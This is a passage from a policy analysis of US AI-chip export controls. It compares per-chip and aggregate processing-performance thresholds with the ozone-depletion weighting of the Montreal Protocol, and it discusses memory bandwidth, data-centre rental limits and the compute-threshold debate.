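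BIS has moved some way towards that view. It says its January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth and requires applicants to report a chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. The general thresholds in 3A090 still use only TPP and performance density.

### From one chip to many

A buyer can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. Meta's figures imply that going from 8,000 to 16,000 H100s made training about 1.9 times as fast, so increasing N speeds up training nearly as much as the formula suggests, at least in a well-run cluster.

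A threshold on each chip only helps to determine how many chips a job takes. The training run in the first section needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If u is 35 per cent, 10,000 H100s finish it in about 200 days and 10,000 H20s in about 3.7 years. To finish in the same time as the H100s, the buyer needs 67,000 H20s, or 6.7 for each H100.

IFP's figures on Chinese orders for the H20 in early 2025 show how the choice of measure changes the size of a purchase. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million chips, which IFP described as over six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, with roughly 200,000 Nvidia chips. Treating all of those as H100s:

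| Measure | 1.3 million H20s relative to Colossus |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6.5 times |
| Total TPP | 0.97 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 7.8 times |

The order was equivalent to about one Colossus for training and several for generating text with a model like Qwen3. A regulator who added up TPP would have seen only the training figure.

Moonshot's system also combines different chips in different places. It sends long prompts to a cluster of 32 H200s, then passes the results over an ordinary network link to 64 H20s in another cluster, which generate the answers. By Moonshot's modelling, this serves 54 per cent more requests than 96 H20s would, and about 15 per cent more than H20s costing the same. The traffic between the clusters takes only 13 per cent of the link's capacity. This works because the AI model being served has an unusually small cache, but it means a company with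 a few strong chips can get more out of a large stock of weak ones.

### Algorithmic progress

Better methods reduce the arithmetic needed for a given level of capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual estimate. It compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

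The threshold has been 4,800 since October 2022. If the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability kept halving at the estimated rate until November 2026, 49 months later, a chip just below the threshold could do about 70 times as much towards that level as it could at the start. The range of halving times puts that figure anywhere from 11 to about 900, which is too uncertain to base a threshold on.

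*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also raises doubts about applying a single rate to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested the important innovations of the period on small models. Even with other published improvements added, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, while earlier work had estimated 22,000-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. If this is right, developers with little computation have gained much less from better methods than the earlier estimate implies, and chips matter more.

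Whether algorithmic progress weakens the controls depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. BIS names two kinds. The first is absolute, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous however good other countries' models are. A fixed threshold becomes less effective against this harm every year as algorithms improve. The second is relative, the worry that China will overtake the United States. If both countries learn the same methods at the same time, the improvement multiplies what each can do with its computing by the same factor and cancels out, much as a uniform error in the ozone weights cancels under a cap.

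Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made a related argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but it also lets the developers with the most computation reach more advanced ones, so those developers will probably encounter dangerous new capabilities first. Chip controls would then give time to prepare defences, but would not permanently prevent others from gaining the capability.

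### Models trained on restricted and domestic chips

DeepSeek's V3 and its successor R1 are the best-known evidence that weaker chips can produce strong models. IFP reports that the vast majority of the chips used to develop them were H800s and H20s. DeepSeek says that turning V3 into R1, which reasons at length before it answers, cost only $294,000 in chip time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits the company with technical breakthroughs and warns American policymakers against attributing its success to theft and propaganda.

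V3 is weaker evidence against TPP than it seems, because the H800 has the full TPP of an H100 and a rule based on TPP alone would have stopped the H800. The H20 is the better test, but there is less evidence about it. IFP concluded from Tencent's reports that the company may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a model of similar size to V3.

In 2025, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own processors, using 13.2 trillion tokens. By Huawei's own account, the model performed on a par with the strongest open models of the time, but training it took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3.

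Developers in China say the shortage affects them. DeepSeek's chief executive has called chip bans a bigger problem than money. When the company released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model's general knowledge still trailed that of leading American systems because the model had been trained with less computation.

The size of the overall gap gives a rough check. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If, like IFP, we assume that the computation in leading training runs grows fivefold a year and that efficiency doubles every eight months, effective computation grows about 14-fold a year, or 4.7-fold in seven months. A Chinese developer with the same methods and a fifth of the computation would trail by about seven months. The observed lag may match a real shortage of chips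 only by coincidence, since Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. But the lag is compatible with computation mattering a great deal.

### The argument over compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the total arithmetic spent on training a model, C in the formula, is the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. Tests of what a model can do can't be run until the model exists, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

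*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes another advantage of chips, which is that they are excludable. A government can stop a shipment of hardware, but it can't easily stop the spread of an algorithm or a data set, because anyone with a copy can make another. Only a few companies can produce advanced chips, which makes the supply easier to watch.

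Hooker (2024) argues against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* because she considers the relationship between computation and risk highly uncertain and quick to change. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Much of a model's ability comes from sources that add little to a count of training operations, such as fine-tuning, access to tools and longer reasoning at the time of use. If governments use computation anyway, she prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index that combines several measures.

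The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler call training computation an imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter, after which regulators test the model itself. Hooker objects that the filter will miss dangerous models, and that later tests won't catch them because nobody tests a model that the filter lets through. Who is right depends on how often a dangerous model takes little computation to train. So far the most capable general models have been among those trained with the most computation at the time of their release, which supports Heim and Koessler. But developers can match them with much less computation a year later, which supports Hooker, at least for harms that older capabilities can still cause.

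Neither Heim nor Hooker has changed position much in later work. In a 2025 piece for RAND, Heim argues that Chinese models could match American ones while the United States kept its real advantage in total computation, which determines how many users and AI agents a country can serve. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that adding computation has become a less reliable route to progress. Her case is strongest for pre-training, the long first stage of training. The growth of inference supports Heim's broader claim about computation but weakens the case for TPP in particular, because inference depends so heavily on memory.

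Chip rules differ from the thresholds in this debate in what follows the filter. Under the January 2026 rule, officials use TPP and memory bandwidth to sort applications and then examine the user, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. A chip just outside 3A090 usually faces no further check, so the outcome there depends entirely on the choice of measure.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges excludability itself. It argues that algorithmic adaptation, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends keeping the controls and adding others, including limits on access to the models. The grey market is an enforcement failure that would affect a better measure than TPP just as much.

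### Who uses the chip, and for what

Most AI computing does nothing dangerous. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that nearly 80 per cent of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Chinese services presumably have a similar mix. But a company can switch a chip from answering such requests to military work in minutes.

The harm is also far from proportional to the number of chips. An open model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of 21 H20s. Their total TPP is about 50,000, the same as three H100s. An intelligence service could run such a model for a small team on so few chips that a limit on large quantities would not apply. Training a new model at that scale takes thousands of chips. TPP is therefore a better guide to who can build advanced models than to who can misuse existing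 ones.

A group can misuse AI without having its own chips. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group used Claude through accounts with Anthropic, so requiring a licence to export hardware would not have prevented its access.

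American rules deal with these differences by setting requirements based on who will hold the chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be passed on. According to BIS, companies headquartered in the United States can send the same chips to their operations in those countries without a licence if they meet reporting requirements. The exporter of an H200 to China must also list the remote users in China, Russia and six other places who will have access to it.

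The location of a company's headquarters is also only a proxy for the harm. The controls cover Chinese hospitals as well as Chinese arms makers, and an American company can rent computing power to a customer who lies about its plans. Still, the location gives some information about the harm that no property of the chip can provide.

### A chip and a tonne of CFC-11

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, so a regulator who knows the tonnage needs no information about the owner. The gas is useful in a refrigerator or a foam panel but not in the air, so the only downside to preventing an emission is the expense. A chip, by contrast, uses the same arithmetic for beneficial and harmful work. Keeping 1,000 chips from a restricted country also prevents the translation, medical research and shopping advice that most of them would have provided.

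The harm done by a tonne of an ozone-depleting substance also changes slowly. Legal ozone depletion potentials can be wrong by a factor of two or three, as the table of legal and scientific values showed, but a tonne of CFC-11 does roughly the same damage in 2026 as it did in 1987. By contrast, the capability a developer can get from a given amount of TPP may have grown more than tenfold in four years.

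Scientists can also check ODPs against observations. They measure chlorine in the stratosphere, compare the ozone loss with their models' predictions, and correct a gas's ODP when the two disagree. No comparable record exists for chips. Governments keep most of what they know about AI in weapons programmes secret, and nobody has a count of attacks per unit of computing power that could show whether 21,000 TPP is too high or too low. Researchers can measure how fast an H20 generates text to within a few per cent, but they can only judge how much that speed adds to the danger.

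## US rules that add up processing performance across many chips

A threshold for each chip puts no limit on how many chips a buyer can collect. In 2025 and 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three rules that add up TPP across many chips. The sum, aggregate TPP, works like a total in ODP tonnes, with each chip's TPP as its weight:

aggregate TPP = Σ TPP × number of chips

In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that capped this sum for whole countries, but it never enforced the rule. It used the sum in January 2026 to compare sales in China with sales in the United States, and in November 2026 to decide when a data centre's suppliers need a licence.

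### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send any 3A090.a chip to any country. BIS's earlier controls dealt with small numbers of chips reaching China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS was now concerned about large clusters in other countries, because someone might steal an advanced model trained on one, and because Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries.

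Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could avoid the licence by certifying that they met certain conditions. The strict treatment of arms-embargoed countries and Macau did not change. Every other country, including Poland and India, got a cap measured in TPP. The table gives the main limits in H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Limit | Million TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
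| Licence-free shipments to one company in a year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country's total, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS would normally have approved export applications until a country reached its cap of 790 million TPP, and would have refused them after that. A government that promised to protect the chips could have had its cap raised by up to 100 per cent. Chips that broke, left the country or were transferred to a new owner would have stopped counting towards the cap.

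The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* sets out the licence-free allowance. Each recipient's annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP covered shipments from all suppliers combined. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. But BIS counted only licensed chips towards the country cap, so thirty unrelated companies, each taking its full allowance, could have brought 807 million TPP into a country in one year without using any of the cap.

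For the largest cloud companies, BIS limited shares of total TPP instead of setting fixed amounts. An approved company from an allied country could place at most 25 per cent of its total TPP outside the allied countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one non-allied country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its TPP in the United States. Because companies own many types of chip, weighting each chip by its TPP affects how many they can place in a country. A company with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 of the newer B200s, which have 36,000 TPP each, would have a total of 5.18 billion TPP. Seven per cent of that is 363 million TPP, or about 22,900 H100s or 10,100 B200s. A 7 per cent limit on the number of chips would have allowed 14,000 of either type.

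In one place BIS described the country cap as a cumulative total for all three years, but in another it planned to measure progress by adding up what it had licensed "in a given calendar year". If the count had restarted from zero each January, the cap would have allowed three times as much over the three years.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

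### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue, objected to the caps a month before that deadline. Its members stood to lose sales, but this does not affect the validity of several of the objections, which concern the arithmetic.

The association pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. Luxembourg could therefore have had roughly 2,000 times as much computing power per person. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by setting each country's cap as a share of its own past use. A cap based on past purchases would have caused the opposite complaint here, because it rewards whoever bought first.

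One large cloud company could have filled a country's whole allocation, and the association expected companies to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. BIS had tried to prevent this by requiring a firm purchase order with each application and normally limiting licences to one year. Those conditions make it harder to reserve room for chips that nobody has ordered, but they don't stop a company that really wants 50,000 chips from applying for them.

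Another objection was that the same chip could be counted several times, because silicon wafers, dies and finished chips often cross several borders during manufacture. In the association's example, chips with a true total of 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million TPP to the totals of the countries they passed through. The Montreal formula for consumption avoids this by subtracting exports from imports, so a country that only handles the goods has zero consumption. BIS instead left shipments to private companies for chip development and production out of the caps. The association replied that this exemption did not cover checking, repair or refurbishment.

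The association also called the 26.9 million allowance "already outdated". The TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years, and those members expected it to keep doubling or tripling. Even a buyer who needed the same number of chips each year would therefore have outgrown the allowance.

### A ratio for one product

The January 2026 rule sets thresholds of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for each chip, and it also limits the quantity exported. The exporter must show that the aggregate TPP it sends to China and Macau is at most 50 per cent of the aggregate TPP it has shipped to US customers "for the same advanced computing commodities" since the product's US launch.

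For a single product, the TPP in this formula does nothing. Write w for the chip's TPP, and q for the number of chips sent to each place:

w × q(China) ≤ 0.5 × w × q(US)

The chip's total processing performance, w, cancels out. A company that has sold 100,000 H200s to American users can send up to 50,000 to China, whether each H200 scores 10,000 or 20,000. Methyl bromide's ODP likewise doesn't affect its limit, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex.

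BIS's own introduction to the rule describes the limit as a share of "the total product shipped", with no mention of TPP. The two descriptions would differ only if BIS accepted two versions of a chip as the same commodity. Suppose a company had sold 100,000 chips with 20,000 TPP to American customers and wanted to send China a version with 10,000 TPP:

- Counting chips, it could send 50,000.
- Counting TPP, it could send 100,000.

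This reading is probably too generous to the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identifies the product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so a chip with half the TPP seems to be a different commodity that would need its own American sales. The same question might arise if an application covered several products and BIS added them together.

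Unlike a Montreal cap, the ratio also sets no fixed total. Every two H200s sold in the United States allow one to be sold in China. New products add no allowance, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A ratio is a sensible choice for BIS's aim of keeping the destination's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. Counting all chips, the ratio is well below half, because American customers also buy large numbers of newer chips scoring over 21,000, which BIS presumptively refuses to license for China.

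### Twelve million TPP in a data centre

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in places such as Malaysia. In its November 2026 rule, BIS therefore requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Only the capacity those companies can use counts towards the 12 million.

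National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how many chips of each type it takes to cross the line:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The weights matter here because a data centre can mix chips. If it rents 400 H200s and 150 B200s to Chinese companies, their total processing performance is 6.3 million plus 5.4 million, or 11.7 million. One more server with eight B200s takes the total just over the 12 million limit. The operator could get back under it by dropping two H200s, just as a country under the Montreal Protocol can make room for one CFC by cutting back on another.

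The 758 H200s draw about half a megawatt. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new line is far lower. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 8 × 10²⁴ a year at 35 per cent of peak. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company just below the line could train a model of that size in about five months. The larger example in the first section, at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about seven years.

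When a company crosses the line, the supplier has to apply for a licence, which BIS considers case by case. The line is therefore a notch rather than a cap, like the ones for single chips but applied to the total across many chips. An operator has little reason to offer its Chinese customers 12.1 million TPP when it could offer 11.9 million without applying for a licence.

#### Whether weaker chips count as zero

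Chips below the 3A090 thresholds seem to add nothing to aggregate TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum over the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, and the rule covers the items in 3A090, other than memory, and in the related entries for computers. National Law Review describes it more loosely, as the sum over all the chips in a group. If WilmerHale is right, a data centre could rent 700 H200s and 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company and report 11.1 million TPP. The H20s would add another 23.7 million if they counted.

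The question matters only in data centres that mix the two. BIS requires a licence under this rule only to supply covered items, so a foreign data centre that held only H20s would not trigger it under either reading. The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance counted even chips in the lighter category, 3A090.b, as zero. The November rule covers both categories.

The per-chip thresholds decide which chips count toward the capped total, so a designer who gets a product under them, as Nvidia did with the H20, also removes it from the total. The chip then has a weight of zero, which has the same effect on the total as leaving a solvent off the Montreal Protocol's list.

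#### Splitting across sites

The 12 million figure applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and they can be linked by a digital connection alone. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by moving half its chips to a second building on the same network.

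Unlinked sites appear to count separately. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 110 million, or about 6,900 H200s. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. But ten separate sites can answer questions for ten groups of users almost as well as one large site. The linking test therefore limits training more effectively than it limits running finished models. It is also unclear whether sites count as linked when only the customer's own software connects them.

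The law firms describe the customers differently too. Katten refers to 12 million TPP going to "a" company from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight refers to access for such entities in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 2 million TPP from one data centre, its suppliers would need a licence under Holland & Knight's wording but not under Katten's. Operators who want to be safe will presumably add up the TPP rented by all such customers.

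BIS also says that an older control, from 2023, applies when one company from a restricted country is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| Data centre's total TPP | Used by one Chinese company | Share | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 million | 60% | Yes, under the older control |
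| 100 million | 11 million | 11% | No |
| 100 million | 13 million | 13% | Yes, under the new one |

The share in the older test does not depend on the size of the data centre, so even a very small one can meet it. Morrison Foerster says BIS's account of what the law already required is contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and that Congress has not passed a bill that would have given BIS clearer authority.

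### One cap filled with different chips

None of these rules is a full equivalent of the Montreal basket, because none sets a single enforced cap on the combined total of every type of chip. If the H200 were the reference chip, with a weight of 1 like CFC-11 in ODP, a cap of 10,000 H200s would equal 158 million TPP.

A buyer could fill the cap with 10,000 H200s, about 66,900 H20s, 4,400 B200s or 2,900 B300s, and the total peak arithmetic, as measured by TPP, would be the same. For training, the cap therefore works roughly as its designers would want, apart from differences in software and in the links between chips.

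Two buyers could use the same allowance, and one could have eleven times the other's memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists 4,000 gigabytes a second for the H20, 4,800 for the H200 and 8,000 for both the B200 and the B300. The 66,900 H20s would have as much memory bandwidth as 55,700 H200s, and the 2,900 B300s would have as much as 4,900 H200s.

A company that mainly wants to generate text would therefore fill the cap with H20s if it could. The H20s would need many more servers and about 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H200s, but they would provide more memory bandwidth per watt.

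Another weakness of a TPP cap is that it counts performance some buyers don't need. The B300 scores 50 per cent more than the B200, largely because Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic faster, and its memory bandwidth is no higher. Each B300 therefore uses 50 per cent more of a buyer's allowance than a B200, even if the buyer has no use for 4-bit numbers.

### Putting memory bandwidth into the weights

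An obvious repair is to include memory bandwidth in each chip's weight. One way is to divide the chip's TPP by the H200's, divide its memory bandwidth by the H200's, and take a weighted average of the two:

weight = (1 − s) × (TPP / 15,832) + s × (bandwidth / 4,800)

Here s is the share given to memory. With s = 0, the weight is relative TPP. The table also shows the weights for s = 0.5 and for memory alone.

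| Chip | TPP only | Half and half | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 1.97 | 1.67 |
| B300 | 3.41 | 2.54 | 1.67 |

The H20's weight more than triples if TPP and memory count equally, compared with counting TPP alone. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, so their weights differ only when memory also counts. The H20 has a greater weight than the H100 only when memory makes up more than about 86 per cent of the measure.

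The ranking of what a buyer would choose changes more. With the same cap of 10,000 H200s, the half-and-half weights allow the following, with each total expressed as a number of H200s:

| Chip | Chips allowed | Total arithmetic | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 20,300 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B200 | 5,100 | 11,500 | 8,500 |
| B300 | 3,900 | 13,400 | 6,600 |

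For generating text, the H20 is still the best way to use the allowance, but its advantage over the B300 falls from elevenfold to less than threefold. For training, the buyer used to be indifferent between the chips but now prefers the B300, which provides more than four times the H20's arithmetic for the same allowance. If memory had all the weight, that gap would be more than elevenfold.

No single set of weights makes the chips equal for both jobs. The right value of s depends on how much the regulator fears new models compared with wide use of existing ones, and on the design of the models, as StepFun's figures for the H20 and the H800 showed. An ODP doesn't require such a choice, because CFC-12 destroys ozone in only one way that matters.

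A regulator could instead set two caps, one on total TPP and one on total memory bandwidth, each equal to the total for 10,000 H200s. The bandwidth cap would then limit a buyer of only H20s to 12,000 chips, and the TPP cap would limit a buyer of only B300s to 2,900. A buyer could still reach both caps by combining about 6,700 H20s with 2,600 B300s, using the B300s to process prompts and the H20s to generate answers, much as Moonshot's system divides the work. That buyer would have no more TPP or memory bandwidth than one with 10,000 H200s, although the specialised chips might use that capacity better.

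The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2006 that, since 1999, people had suggested adding memory or link bandwidth to its formula for rating computers. It found that these alternatives were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than the existing formula. This objection is weaker now because the January 2026 rule defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the rate between a chip and all its working memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package, and requires an independent laboratory to check the figure before export. BIS could use the same figure as a weight.

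### A stock that lasts for years

The Montreal limits apply to a flow. A country gets an allowance for each year's production and consumption, regardless of what it used the year before. Computing power is a stock, because a chip that arrives this year still works several years later.

A yearly limit and a limit on the total stock are related in the same way as a gas's yearly release and the amount in the air. If chips last five years, a company that received the Diffusion Rule's full 26.9 million TPP every year would eventually have about 135 million in service, or about 8,500 H100s. A country limited to a stock of 790 million TPP could import only about 158 million a year once it reached the limit, to replace worn-out chips. A yearly limit therefore allows a much larger stock than the yearly figure suggests, and a limit on the stock becomes much stricter once the country reaches it.

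BIS called its country cap an "installed base", but it planned to count only exports from January 2025 onward, not chips that had arrived earlier. The Montreal Protocol has a similar gap, since its limits never covered the CFCs already in refrigerators and foam when the caps began.

Limits on a stock also need records of what leaves it. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale as reasons to stop counting a chip, and an inspector would have had to visit the data centre to check most of them. An owner could have made room for a new chip by reporting a working one as broken. The Protocol similarly lets a country deduct gas that it destroys, but only if it uses a method that the parties have approved.

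The November rule measures the computing power that restricted companies can use, but not how long they use it. A company with 11 million TPP is below the threshold whether it uses that power for a week or for five years. Over five years, it could carry out nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times what DeepSeek needed for V3. Because TPP is a speed and an ODP tonne is an amount, a closer equivalent would multiply TPP by hours of use, which cloud companies already record for billing.

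### Fixed limits and growing clusters

The treaty's caps fall on purpose, and their effect does not depend on what anyone else does. A fixed limit on computing power becomes smaller every year compared with the clusters that leading developers build. BIS's own figures show how quickly it expected this to happen. It set the allocations for approved data-centre companies about 12 months behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models, so the allocation for early 2026 reveals its estimate of the frontier in early 2025:

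- Early 2025: 1.9 billion TPP, or about 120,000 H100s. The country cap of 790 million was 42 per cent of that.
- Early 2026: 5.1 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100s. The same cap was 16 per cent.

As frontier clusters grew, a country's cap would have fallen from nearly half of one cluster's total processing performance to less than a sixth in a year, even with no change by BIS. The November rule's 12 million is about a quarter of one per cent of a frontier cluster's total in early 2026.

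Whether this is a fault depends on which of the two harms in the previous section matters more. If it is the relative harm of China overtaking the United States, a limit that shrinks compared with the frontier gets stricter over time, and may become stricter than BIS intended. If it is the absolute harm of a model that can help make a weapon, the limit gets looser as algorithms improve.

The number of chips that fit under a fixed threshold also shrinks as chips get faster. It takes 223 B300s to exceed 12 million TPP, so three 72-chip racks stay just under. If TPP per chip rises fourfold again in two years, 56 chips will be enough, and a single rack rented to a Chinese bank will need a licence. Percentage limits, such as the 7 per cent for cloud companies and the 50 per cent for the H200, avoid this because both sides of the comparison grow together. But neither limits the total computing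 power that a restricted user can gather.

BIS could raise the 12 million threshold on a published schedule, as it planned to do for approved data-centre companies in the Diffusion Rule. It is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds sites together.
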